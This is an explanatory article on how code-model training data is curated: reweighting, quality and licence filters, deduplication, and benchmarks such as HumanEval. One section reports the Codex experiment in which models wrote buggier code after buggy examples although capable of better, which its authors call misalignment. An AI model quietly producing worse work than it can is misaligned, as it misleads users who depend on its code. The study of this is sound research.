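# Curating the code that language models are trained on: deduplication, licence and quality filters, and synthetic textbooks

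## What a code model learns from public repositories

A code model is a language model trained on large amounts of source code. Programmers use code models to finish half-written functions, turn English descriptions into programs and, as part of an agent, change whole projects. Most of the training data comes from public repositories, the project folders that programmers publish on sites such as GitHub. These contain well-maintained libraries, homework, abandoned experiments, configuration files and many copies of the same code.

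In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the contents of public repositories. A model that does this well also writes similar code, mistakes included, but users want code that works. Here, typical code means code as it occurs in public repositories, in the same proportions, and good code means code that is correct, secure, maintainable and fit for what the user wants. Developers try to narrow the gap between typical and good code partly through curation, which means choosing which files enter the training set, in what form and how often.

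### Predicting the next token

A model processes code as a sequence of tokens, which are words, parts of words, symbols or runs of spaces. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that actually comes next in the file. For a file with tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss that training minimises is

L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

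where q is the model's probability. Averaged over files drawn from a corpus with distribution p, this loss splits into two terms:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the corpus, the unpredictability of the code itself, which no model can remove. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the corpus. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so a model that matches the corpus distribution exactly has the lowest possible loss. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), a paper on the confidence of language models, draws the same conclusion from the same identity. The imitation objective is to match the training data regardless of its merits, including whether the programs in it run.

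In a hypothetical training set, 60% of the files that set up AES encryption (a standard cipher) select ECB, a mode that is insecure for most purposes, and 40% select a safe mode. A model that copies these proportions has an average loss of 0.67 on this choice, in natural logarithms. A model that selects ECB only 10% of the time has a higher loss, 1.42, so further training would push it back towards the insecure option. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex, reports that Codex models of several sizes often produced clearly insecure settings, including ECB, when asked to create encryption keys.

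Real models stop short of the minimum and spread probability too widely. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, proved that once such training has converged, the model's average entropy exceeds that of the data by exactly the remaining divergence. They checked a form of this result on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, and it held closely. The models put some probability on continuations that the data do not contain, rather than becoming overconfident about the common ones. For code, this suggests that fitting the corpus more closely reduces the mistakes that come from a poor fit, but not those the model has learned accurately from the corpus itself.

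The usual sampling settings make this problem worse. Developers usually generate a single answer at a low temperature, which concentrates the output on the most probable tokens. Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best for single answers from a mid-sized Codex model. At that temperature, the ECB share in the example rises from 60% to 88%, because a low temperature favours the most common option.

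### Curation as reweighting

Let x be the beginning of a file and y its continuation, and give each file a weight w(x,y), the number of times it counts in training. Training then draws on the distribution p(x,y)w(x,y), rescaled to sum to one. Dividing by the total for a given x yields the distribution that the model is fitted to:

p'(y|x) = p(y|x)w(x,y) / Σ_y p(y|x)w(x,y)

The selection weight w of a file is 0 if the file is removed, 1 if it is left alone, and above 1 if it is repeated. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, studied models retrained on selected samples of their own output. They derived that, if the model fits the selected data exactly, its new distribution is the old one multiplied by the selection weight. The same algebra applies to files from GitHub. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language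 Models with Human Preferences*, changed the loss instead. Their filter sets the loss to zero for every document that scores below a threshold, and a softer variant multiplies the loss by a factor that grows exponentially with the score.

The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the language model's developers weighted its training code by quality. They sorted the files with a trained classifier, repeated the high-quality ones, used the moderate ones once and dropped the low-quality ones.

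The formula depends on the ratio between the weights of competing continuations. In the encryption example, deleting half of the ECB files lowers the ECB share from 60% to 43%, and so does using every safe file twice. Deleting nine in ten ECB files lowers it to 13%. A filter that deletes half of the ECB files and half of the safe ones leaves the share at 60%, so even a strict filter may not improve security if its score is unrelated to security. Reweighting also cannot produce a continuation that the corpus lacks, because zero times any weight is zero, so a person or a model has to write that code.

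Korbak and colleagues tested the prediction on a small scale. They trained models of 124 million parameters on 1.5 million Python files and scored each line by its violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide. Among the training objectives they compared, filtering produced the output with the fewest violations. The models shifted towards the files that remained after filtering, though the test covered only style that a simple program can check.

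The formula also assumes that the model fits its weighted corpus perfectly. In practice, a model also learns syntax, libraries and idioms from mediocre files, and it loses what it would have learned from them when they are filtered out. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, on web text, large models with enough training benefit even from nominally poor documents. The formula describes what a model will imitate, but not how much it can learn from a smaller corpus.

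### Codex and the buggy-context experiment

Codex, an early version of which powered the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, was trained on lightly curated code. In May 2020 OpenAI collected 179 GB of unique Python files, each under 1 MB, from 54 million public repositories. Chen and colleagues removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits, which left 159 GB. They did not filter for correctness, so buggy files that passed these rules had the same weight as sound ones. They then trained GPT models of up to 12 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this material. A sister model, trained to write descriptions of functions, produced lines such as "I just found this function online".

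The same paper describes an experiment on whether models imitate bugs. It uses 158 problems from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks scored by unit tests. For 30 of them, Chen and colleagues wrote an additional solution with a subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a one-character typo. Code with this kind of bug usually runs without an error message but returns a wrong answer. One of these solutions should list the planets between two given planets, but it returns an empty list when the caller names the outer planet first.

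The team tested Codex models of different sizes on prompts that placed three correct worked examples, three subtly buggy ones, or none before each task. They drew the examples at random from the 30 problems, excluding the task itself. Some prompts also included an instruction to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs. The team ran every model on every version of the prompts and counted how often the output passed the tests.

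Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained buggy examples than when it contained correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. Adding an instruction to write correct code narrowed the gap only a little. Even with no examples, the models did significantly worse than with correct ones, so their default output was below what they could produce.

McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling*, a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, that correctness after buggy examples still rose with model size, but more slowly than after clean ones. They class the result as unwanted imitation. Buggy code in the corpus tends to be followed by more buggy code, so a model that learns to predict the corpus better also becomes more accurate at predicting those later bugs.

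A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the mechanism. Suppose that half of the files come from careful programmers, who put a bug in 5% of their functions, and half from careless ones, who put a bug in 40%. With no context, a model that imitates these files perfectly writes a bug in 22.5% of functions. After three correct functions, the author is more likely to be careful, and the rate falls to 12%. After three buggy functions, the author is almost certainly careless, and the rate rises to 40%. Codex's results fell in the same order. A small model that cannot tell the two kinds of author apart would show a smaller difference.

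Chen and colleagues call this behaviour misalignment and distinguish it from incompetence. They define a model as misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, although it is capable of outputting A and of telling whether the user wants A or B. A model counts as capable if a better prompt, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or a similar technique can bring out the ability. The results after correct examples show that Codex could write code with fewer bugs. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because the team assumed, without measuring it, that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to recognise the instruction to write correct code.

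Another possible explanation is that buggy examples are so unlike the training data that the model is unable to write good code after them, which would be a failure of robustness. Chen and colleagues think this is unlikely to be a large factor, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they chose bugs of a common kind. Their argument from the makeup of the corpus is reasonable, but prompts with unusual but correct examples would have tested the explanation more directly.

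Their first suggestion is to curate the pretraining data more carefully and remove buggy or insecure code. With the invented numbers, if a filter removed nine in ten careless files, the bug rate without context would fall from 22.5% to about 8%. After three buggy functions it would still be 39%, because such a context is still far more likely to come from a careless file that slipped through the filter than from a careful one. This kind of curation improves the model's default behaviour much more than its behaviour inside a bad codebase.

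They also propose keeping poor code but labelling it, then asking for the "high quality" label when the model is in use. Korbak and colleagues later tried this by putting a marker for good or bad style before each line. It greatly reduced style violations, though filtering reduced them further. Chen and colleagues noted that most people find bug-free code very hard to write, so developers who want to fine-tune on it might have to obtain it by filtering with formal analysis or other measures of quality.

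### Good code and instructive code

A quality filter has to score code, but "good" covers several properties that can vary independently. Correct code does what its specification requires. Secure code withstands attack. Maintainable code is easy for another programmer to read and change. Code that suits the user's needs solves the problem at hand within the project's speed requirements, libraries and conventions. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, uses a similar division based on the ISO/IEC 25010 standard, but its fourth property is efficiency.

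The measurements that Kadam collects show that correctness, security, structural quality and speed are only loosely connected, so selecting files for one of them gives no assurance about the others. In BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write the server side of web applications, attacks succeeded against around half of each model's correct programs. On a set of C# tasks, the correlation between correctness and structural quality was 0.075, close to zero. GPT-4's solutions to one set of programming problems took on average about three times as long to run as the human reference solutions.

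Quality filters catch some flaws in public code. *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024) used a compiler, a quality model and hand-written rules to remove files with syntax errors, poor readability or low modularity. A compiler rejects code that cannot run, but it accepts a program that runs and gives the wrong answer, or one that builds a database query from unchecked user input.

Several well-known filters score a different property, which is how instructive a file would be for someone learning to program. A short, commented implementation of a sorting algorithm scores well, although a working programmer would call the library function instead. A device driver may be correct, necessary and well tested but teach a beginner very little. A tutorial can explain database access clearly and still contain the insecure query just mentioned. In the formula, such a filter raises w for clear explanation, and the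 other properties improve only as far as they accompany it. The filter may still be useful, since a model is in some sense a learner and may learn more from explained code. Experiments have to settle whether it does, separately from whether the selected code is good.

### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@k

Most controlled comparisons of training data report results on two benchmarks from 2021, HumanEval and MBPP. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released with Codex, has 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the model a function's name, arguments and description, and an average of 7.7 unit tests check the function it writes. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already contained solutions to many published ones. MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), from Google Research, has 974 short tasks with three tests each. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes them as tasks that entry-level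 programmers should be able to solve.

The usual score is pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled solutions passes all of a problem's tests. To compute it, Chen and colleagues draw n samples, count the c that pass, and take

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose that 3 of 10 samples pass. Then pass@1 is 0.30. For pass@5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples from the ten, and 21 of them contain no passing solution, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.92. The tempting shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ gives 0.83 and is biased.

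The largest Codex model's score rose with k, from 28.8% at k = 1 to 46.8% at k = 10 and 72.3% at k = 100. For many problems, then, the model could produce a correct solution but usually did not. Pass@1 is close to what a user sees when given one suggestion, while pass@100 is more relevant to a developer who can run tests on a hundred candidates.

The benchmarks' few short tests miss bugs. *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, adds an average of 754 tests per problem. Kadam reports that the additional tests lowered pass@k by as much as 28.9% and changed the ranking of models. Neither original benchmark scores security, readability or speed, and testing single functions shows little about how a model handles a project with many files. Current models also score so close to the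 maximum on both that the results no longer separate them well, although the benchmarks remain useful for reading older experiments on small models.

A model's benchmark score may rise because its training set has come to resemble the benchmark, even if the quality of the code has not improved. Chen and colleagues suspected that the classes, scripts and configuration files on GitHub were lowering Codex's score on HumanEval, and further training on correct standalone functions raised its pass@1 to 37.7%. Those functions were both more correct and more like the test than the GitHub code, so the gain could have come from either difference or both.

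The benchmark problems may also be in the training data. Kadam cites evidence that popular code benchmarks overlap substantially with open pretraining corpora and that models score higher on the overlapping problems. Developers respond with decontamination, the removal of files that contain or closely resemble benchmark problems. *DeepSeek-Coder* excluded any code that shared a run of ten consecutive units of text with the test data, but a copied solution with renamed variables can get past a rule like that.

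## Removing duplicate files

Programmers often copy code. They fork repositories (creating a full copy under a new owner), paste other people's libraries into their own projects, and start projects from the same templates. Kocetkov, Li and colleagues (2022) counted the copies while building *The Stack*, a public training set for code models. Their crawl of 137 million GitHub repositories found 51.76 billion files, of which 5.28 billion were unique, so each unique file appeared about ten times on average.

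A file with a thousand copies in the dataset counts a thousand times in training, although nobody decided to give it that weight. Deduplication brings the weight of each file back towards one.

### Exact copies

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. Identical files always produce the same hash and different files almost never do, so a program can remove exact copies by hashing every file and keeping one file per hash. Kocetkov and colleagues used the hashes of Git, the version-control system behind GitHub. In *OpenCoder*, the report on a code model with public training data, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024) used SHA-256 instead and found that nearly 75% of their files were exact copies.

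Comparing file hashes misses every copy that someone has edited, because even a new copyright year or an extra space changes the hash. After removing exact copies, Kocetkov and colleagues found that near-duplicates (files almost identical to another file) made up 38.6% of the files in the permissively licensed part of their crawl and 53.7% of its volume.

### Measuring the overlap between two files

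To find near-duplicates, a program first reduces each file to a set of n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The pipeline for The Stack splits the text at every character that is not a letter or a digit, which discards punctuation and operators. A common measure of how alike two sets A and B are is their Jaccard similarity, the number of n-grams they share divided by the number that occur in either:

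J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The function `def area(width, height): return width * height` and a copy named `size` instead of `area` share four of six distinct words if n is 1, a similarity of 0.67. If n is 5, they share one of five runs, a similarity of 0.20. Longer runs are more sensitive to edits, but they also take word order into account. A small edit matters little in a long file. Changing one word in the middle of a 1,000-word file with no repeated runs lowers the 5-gram similarity only to 0.99.

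### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

Comparing every pair among 5.28 billion files would take about 14 billion billion comparisons. Most large pipelines avoid this with MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing.

MinHash replaces each set of n-grams with a short signature. A hash function gives every n-gram in a file a number that looks random, and the program keeps only the smallest one. The smallest number across two files is equally likely to come from any n-gram in their union, and the files' minimums match exactly when both files contain that n-gram. The probability of a match therefore equals the files' Jaccard similarity. Repeating the procedure with 256 hash functions gives each file a signature of 256 numbers. The share of positions at which two signatures agree estimates the similarity, with a typical error of about 0.03 when the true value is 0.7.

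Locality-sensitive hashing (LSH) then picks out the pairs worth comparing. It cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and puts files with an identical band into the same bucket. Two files become a candidate pair if they share at least one bucket. For files with similarity s, all r numbers in a band agree with probability s^r, so the probability that at least one band matches is

P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

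With 32 bands of 8 numbers, which use up a signature of 256, the probability rises steeply:

| Similarity s | Probability of becoming a candidate pair |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 | 0.42 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 0.997 |
| 0.85 | 0.99996 |

More numbers per band make a match harder, and more bands make it easier. With b bands of r numbers each, a match becomes likely at a similarity of roughly (1/b)^(1/r), which is 0.65 in this example. Huang and colleagues report 16 bands of 128 numbers, which would raise this threshold to 0.98. A pair with similarity 0.95 would then have only a 2% chance of matching, which may be why their near-duplicate step removed only 6% of file volume. If the two numbers are swapped in their report, the threshold would be 0.74, which is closer to common practice.

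Some candidate pairs are false matches, so a pipeline can compute each pair's actual similarity and discard pairs below a threshold. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a 2026 successor to the original dataset, with 224 million repositories, does this with 256 hash functions, 5-grams and a threshold of 0.7. It then links the remaining pairs into groups. If file A resembles B and B resembles C, all three join the same group, even if A and C have little in common. Kocetkov and colleagues addressed this by keeping enough files from each group that every removed file resembled at least one that was kept.

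### Choosing which copy to keep

Most pipelines keep one file per group, and many choose it by popularity. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes the rule for the dataset's second edition, which ranks files by their repository's forks and stars (bookmarks GitHub users give to projects they like) and breaks ties by the latest commit, or saved change. Huang and colleagues also ranked files by stars and then by latest commit. The Stack v3's rule uses stars, forks and licence, and then favours the older repository. The full version of that dataset includes every near-duplicate, labelled with a group number, so that developers can apply their own rule.

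Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *UltraData-Code*, kept about half of each group of near-duplicates instead of a single file, choosing the most-starred copies first. This cut their corpus from about 6.6 billion files to 3.98 billion. Since the rule removes no more than about half of any group, at least roughly 80% of the files must have had a near-duplicate. The rule also preserves much of the original weighting, because a group of a thousand files still leaves about five hundred near-copies.

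### Effects on benchmark scores

Kocetkov and colleagues tested near-deduplication in an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient of the training recipe and holds the rest fixed. They trained models of 350 million parameters from scratch on Python files, with and without near-duplicates. Exact copies were already gone from every training set, and each model processed 235.9 billion tokens. The team did this once with permissively licensed files only and once with files under any licence or none. The scores are percentages:

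| Training files | Near-duplicates | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licences | Kept | 10.99 | 27.21 | 11.60 | 44.99 |
| Permissive licences | Removed | 13.94 | 37.00 | 15.94 | 54.69 |
| All licences | Kept | 13.11 | 36.67 | 17.41 | 53.59 |
| All licences | Removed | 16.60 | 44.00 | 22.99 | 61.00 |

Removing near-duplicates improved every score. Pass@1 rose by about 3 points on HumanEval and by 4 to 6 on MBPP, and pass@100 rose by 7 to 10 points on both.

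After training the models, the team discovered that some training files contained HumanEval problems. This contamination is unlikely to explain the gains from deduplication, because deduplication had slightly reduced the number of affected files, from 336 to 292 in the permissive set. The team also removed the affected files from the deduplicated sets and retrained. HumanEval pass@1 fell from 13.94% to 12.89% for the model trained on permissive files but rose from 16.60% to 17.34% for the model trained on all files. This mixed result suggests that a difference of about one point in these experiments may be noise, whereas the gains from deduplication are larger and consistent.

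In *SantaCoder*, Ben Allal, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether a stricter search for duplicates would help further. The original pipeline for The Stack used single words and a similarity threshold of 0.85. On a sample of 200,000 Python files, they found that MinHash with these settings produced about 20% false positives, matched pairs whose real similarity was below the threshold. Longer n-grams reduced the false positives but increased the false negatives, or missed duplicates. As a compromise, they chose 5-grams with a threshold of 0.7, which removed another 16% to 20% of the files. The additional misses were mostly pairs with lower similarity, and among pairs above 0.85 the share of missed duplicates fell from 35% to 24%.

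Ben Allal and colleagues then trained models of 1.1 billion parameters on 118 billion tokens of Python, Java and JavaScript, and tested them on HumanEval and MBPP, using translated versions for Java and JavaScript. They report that the stricter setting raised pass@100 by 1 to 3 points on HumanEval and 1 to 4 on MBPP. HumanEval pass@1 rose from 12% to 13% in Python, from 10% to 13% in Java and from 12% to 14% in JavaScript.

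These gains came on top of The Stack's own near-deduplication, which had already removed the most obvious copies. The gains were small, but pass@100 rose in all three languages on both benchmarks. On a different test, which required the model to restore a missing line exactly, accuracy rose by 2 to 3 points in Python and Java but fell from 61% to 57% in JavaScript.

The stricter approach became common. BigCode adopted a stronger method in version 1.2 of *the stack dedup*, its deduplicated edition of The Stack. The dataset shrank from 3 to 2.7 terabytes, partly because BigCode also removed code at developers' request.

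### Why fewer copies help

One reason to remove duplicates is that a fixed training budget then covers more distinct code. In the permissive Python files of The Stack, near-duplicates made up 58% of the volume, so a model trained on all the files spent more than half of its tokens on code very similar to other code in the corpus.

If a token covers about three characters, the model in the ablation went through the smaller, deduplicated dataset around nine times, compared with about four times for the full set. It still scored higher than the model trained on the full set. Repeating every file equally often therefore seems to do less harm than repeating a few files far more often than the rest.

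Deduplication also reduces memorisation, in which a model learns to reproduce particular passages word for word. *Git History Is a Pangenome* (Chopra, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on repeated data. Some found that models reproduce a passage more often the more copies of it the training data contain. In another, Hernandez and colleagues repeated 0.1% of a corpus a hundred times, and a model with 800 million parameters then did only as well as one with 400 million. Kocetkov and colleagues mention that memorising the copies may use up part of the model's capacity, which could explain the loss in performance.

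### Comparing files, repositories or chunks

Removing duplicates file by file can leave a project incomplete, for example by deleting a module that another file imports. *DeepSeek-Coder* therefore joined all the code in each repository into one document and removed near-duplicate repositories instead of individual files.

Huang and colleagues compared deduplicating individual files with deduplicating whole repositories, using 485 million Python files. File deduplication kept 32.7 billion tokens, and repository deduplication kept 99.5 billion. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set, and the model trained on deduplicated files did much better on HumanEval and MBPP throughout training. In the set deduplicated by repository, 52 billion tokens belonged to files that were exact copies of another file. Two projects that contain the same library but otherwise differ do not count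 as duplicate repositories, so both copies of the library remain.

They also tried cutting the corpus into chunks of 4,096 tokens, the length the model processes at once, and deduplicating those. On its own, this kept 324.7 billion tokens. The team had joined the files in random order before cutting them, so copies of the same file could start at different points in their chunks and sit beside different files, which made them harder to match. When run after file-level deduplication, chunk-level deduplication removed only another 0.04 billion tokens.

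The experiment supports file-level deduplication for training models to write short, standalone functions, as in HumanEval and MBPP. It is weaker evidence against DeepSeek-Coder's argument, which concerns whole projects. Deduplication also seems to have been stricter in the experiment, which kept 30.5 million Python files, than in the published OpenCoder data, which has 109.7 million.

The training version of The Stack v3 removes duplicate files but groups the remaining files by repository. Choosing which copy to keep by its repository's star count also helps, since files from the same popular project tend to be kept together.

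### Renamed and rewritten copies

Renaming variables can hide a copy from MinHash, because each occurrence of a new name changes up to five 5-grams. In *SWHForest*, Pennino, Gurioli and colleagues (2026) searched for such copies by comparing the structure of the code. They parsed 52.1 million files from Stack-Edu, an educational subset of The Stack v2, into syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program nest. For every function, method and class, they removed the names and literal values from the tree and hashed the rest. The functions `def get_name(self): return self.name` and `def get_age(person): return person.age` then have the same hash.

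Many structures still recurred after the files had been near-deduplicated. Excluding very small definitions, the share with a structure that occurred more than 100 times ranged from 4.4% in C to 33.8% in Java, with PHP at 24.9%. In a sample of 100,000 Python and JavaScript files, 73% of these repeated definitions differed in their names or values. Of those, 88% had a similarity below 0.7 to every other definition in their group, so MinHash would not have detected them at its usual threshold. The team inspected 60 pairs of non-identical definitions, and all were boilerplate such as constructors and functions that return a single field.

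The same hashes can find benchmark problems in training data. They matched solutions to 227 of 496 MBPP tasks. The team checked 50 of the matches by hand, and 39 implemented the same task. A search based on shared words would have missed many of the longer matches.

It is less clear whether removing structural duplicates would produce a better model. Deleting a short method from a Java class can break the rest of the file, and programmers want a model to write boilerplate too. Pennino and colleagues list structural deduplication for training as future work.

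Structural hashes also fail to match functions that do the same job in different ways, such as one that uses a loop and one that uses recursion. Methods that compare embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) could in principle group such functions. Chopra notes that researchers have applied these methods to web text but not to the version histories of code.

### Patched and unpatched versions

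None of these methods checks the quality of the code. The original pipeline for The Stack ignored operators, so it treated `i < n` and `i <= n` as identical. If a programmer fixes an off-by-one error by changing only this operator, the buggy and fixed files have a similarity of exactly 1. Adding a missing security check to a long file also leaves most of its n-grams unchanged. In both cases, the two versions end up in the same group, and the rule for choosing which file to keep may select the unfixed one.

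Chopra measured how often a common deduplication tool keeps an outdated version of a file. He tested the script used by BigCode, the collaboration behind the first two editions of The Stack, on every version of every file in 306 randomly chosen repositories. The script keeps the first file it reads in each group of duplicates. When the versions were in an order unrelated to their age, it kept the current version of only 52% of files, and of 40% in a second sample of ten larger, older projects. Sorting the versions from newest to oldest raised the figure to 94% in both samples and added little to the size of the deduplicated dataset.

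Most training sets include only the latest snapshot of each repository, so they contain fewer old versions of files. But forks and pasted libraries are often out of date, and a rule that ranks copies by stars first can keep a popular project's old copy of a library instead of the current version from the library's own repository. Chopra did not measure how often the surviving file lacked a bug fix, or train models to test how much this matters, though The Stack v2 does contain unfixed versions of files that had already been fixed in their own repositories.

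Vulnerable code also spreads by copying. *Beyond the Diff* (2026) presents VulSpot, a dataset of functions labelled by whether they contain a known vulnerability. In one part of the dataset, removing exact duplicates revealed 4,682 cases of identical functions with conflicting labels. Typically, a project had later undone a fix, or someone had copied the unfixed function elsewhere. In the C++ part, 46,708 functions belonged to groups of near-duplicates. Deduplication can reduce how often a vulnerable function appears in the training data, but the remaining copy will still have the flaw if all the copies did.

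Keeping the newest version can make evaluation less reliable by leaving benchmark solutions in the training data. SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real bugs in Python projects, uses the programmers' own fixes as its reference solutions. Chopra found that such a fix typically appears in 18 later versions of the files it changed. The newest version usually contains the fix, so developers have to remove benchmark solutions in a separate step.

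Deduplication also discards information about which code programmers chose to copy. They may copy a function because it works well, or because it appears in a popular but careless tutorial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 distinct files set up encryption insecurely and appear twice each, while 30 do it safely and appear ten times each. Deduplication raises the insecure share from 32% to 70%. If the copy counts are swapped, the insecure share falls from 92% to 70%. The effect on security depends on whether people copied the safe or the insecure code more, which a deduplication program cannot determine.

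## Selecting code by licence and honouring opt-outs

A software licence sets out what other people may do with a piece of code. A permissive licence, such as MIT or Apache 2.0, allows almost any reuse as long as new copies keep the author's name and the licence text. A copyleft licence, such as the GPL, also requires derived works to carry the same terms. Some developers of code models leave out files without a permissive licence, because they want to respect the authors' wishes or reduce their legal risk. In the reweighting formula, these files get a weight of zero. A licence doesn't indicate the quality of the code, so any effect of this filter on bugs or security is accidental.

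### Finding a file's licence

Programmers usually put the licence in a separate file, often named LICENSE or COPYING, in the repository's top-level directory. A detection program has to find that file, identify the licence from its text and decide which source files it applies to.

Licence text is hard to recognise because it varies so much. *The Software Heritage License Dataset (2022 Edition)* (Gonzalez-Barahona, Montes-Leon and colleagues, 2023) contains 6.9 million distinct files whose names suggest licence information. ScanCode, a common detection tool, had 1,879 entries in its licence list at the time, yet millions of the collected files contained a full licence text that differed in some way from all the others. Much of the variation was in copyright lines, blank space and capital letters. Filenames varied too, and one copy of the GPL's text appeared under 662 of them. Exact matching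 would miss most of the text variants, so detection tools report the most likely licence with a confidence score.

For the first edition of The Stack, Kocetkov and colleagues used the licence that the owner had selected on GitHub's website, which was available for 26.4 million repositories. On the other 110.9 million, they ran a detector that listed the likely licence files in each repository and the predicted licences for each file. They took the prediction with the highest confidence for each file and classed a repository as permissive only if all of these licences were permissive.

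The same source file often sits in many repositories, so the team added a second rule that counted a file as permissive if at least one repository containing it was permissive. If a programmer publishes a library under the MIT licence and a hundred students paste it into projects with no licence, the library stays in the dataset. But if someone pastes a GPL file into an MIT project, the GPL file also counts as permissive. Kocetkov and colleagues acknowledge this risk and ask users to report such files.

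Later editions assign licences folder by folder. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024), in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, found no recorded licence for 97% of repositories and used ScanCode on those. Hugging Face follows the same method in The Stack v3. ScanCode reads only files with names such as LICENSE, NOTICE or README, and the pipeline applies any licence it finds to everything in that file's folder and its subfolders. If a project has an MIT licence at the top and the GPL's text in a subfolder, the pipeline for v3 excludes only the subfolder, whereas the detector rule for the first edition would have rejected the whole repository. The pipeline would miss a GPL notice in the opening lines of an ordinary source file, because ScanCode does not read those files.

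### What a permissive filter removes

The first edition's crawl turned up no licence for 82% of repositories. MIT accounted for 9.6% and Apache 2.0 for 2.7%. Keeping only permissive files reduced the data in 30 languages from 29.6 TB to 3.1 TB, and the number of files from 1.63 billion to 317 million. The loss varied widely between languages, as these figures from Kocetkov and colleagues show:

| Language | All files (GB) | Permissive files (GB) | Share kept |
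|---|---|---|---|
| Rust | 79 | 40 | 51% |
| Go | 272 | 118 | 44% |
| Python | 738 | 191 | 26% |
| Java | 1,312 | 271 | 21% |
| HTML | 9,491 | 746 | 8% |
| SQL | 1,439 | 18 | 1% |
| All 30 languages | 29,648 | 3,136 | 11% |

The filter therefore changes the mix of languages a great deal. Rust's share of the corpus rises from 0.3% to 1.3%, while SQL's falls from 4.9% to 0.6%. A developer who wants a model to write database queries may have to find SQL elsewhere or train repeatedly on the little that remains.

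After finishing their experiments, Kocetkov and colleagues also learned that they had listed three weak copyleft licences (MPL, LGPL and EPL) as permissive. Files under these licences made up less than 0.5% of the Python data, so the team did not rerun the experiments. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack*, version 1.1 dropped the three licences and expanded the list of accepted licences from 18 to 193.

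### The cost in benchmark scores

In the ablation's near-deduplicated runs, the model trained on permissively licensed code scored 37% pass@100 on HumanEval, against 44% for the model trained on all licences. It also trailed by about 6 points on MBPP. Removing the files that contained HumanEval problems widened the HumanEval gap to 9.5 points.

Even so, the permissive model did about as well as earlier models of similar size. On HumanEval, the 300-million-parameter Codex had a pass@100 of 36.27%, and CodeGen, an open 350-million-parameter model, had 35.19%. So in 2022 a developer could match published results at this scale without training on copyleft or unlicensed code.

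The comparison does not isolate the effect of the licence, because the permissive dataset was also much smaller. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the permissive model repeated its data more often, going through it around nine times. If near-deduplication removed the same share of both Python sets, the model trained on all licences went through its data a little over twice and trained on almost four times as much distinct code. That difference could explain the whole gap.

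A cleaner test would be to train a third model on a random sample of the all-licence set, equal in size to the permissive set. If that model also scored about 37%, the permissive model's lower score would be due to having less data. If it scored 44%, the cause would be something about the permissive files themselves. They might, for example, include fewer student exercises, which resemble the tasks in HumanEval. Kocetkov and colleagues did not run this comparison.

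It is also unclear whether the 7-point gap applies to current models. The Stack v3's training set has about 4.9 trillion tokens, compared with roughly 200 billion for the first edition, so models may not need to repeat its permissive part as often. But current models are much larger and train on far more tokens than these small ones did.

### Licences and code quality

Licence and quality may be somewhat connected, since someone who adds a licence probably expects other people to use the code and may take more care over it. But adding an MIT licence takes seconds, and plenty of abandoned exercises have one. The Linux kernel, which many experienced programmers review, is under the GPL, so a filter that keeps only permissively licensed code excludes it.

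Kocetkov and colleagues did not compare bugs, security or readability across licences. They remark that permissively licensed files tend to be longer, but their totals are mixed. The average permissive Python file is 8.1 kB, compared with 6.9 kB for all Python files, while the average permissive JavaScript file is 12.4 kB, compared with 27.8 kB for all JavaScript files. Length would be a poor guide to quality anyway, since a long file may be a careful library or a pasted table of data.

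The benchmark scores do not settle the question either, because the datasets compared differ in size as well as licence. A more direct test would be to take equal samples of code from each licence group, in the same languages, and check them for known kinds of flaw.

### Files without a licence

The Stack v2 included both permissively licensed files and files with no detected licence. Lozhkov and colleagues continued to exclude commercially licensed code, because its developers do not intend others to use it commercially. They also excluded copyleft code, because they were unsure how its community felt about training and because there was relatively little of it. They gave no comparable reason for including unlicensed files when they set out the rule, but they probably wanted more data, since most repositories have no licence.

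Across 32 popular languages, the deduplicated data grew from 0.88 TB in the first edition to 6.46 TB in the second, and Python grew from 64 GB to 233 GB. Part of this growth came from a newer crawl and a higher limit on file size, so unlicensed code accounts for only some of it.

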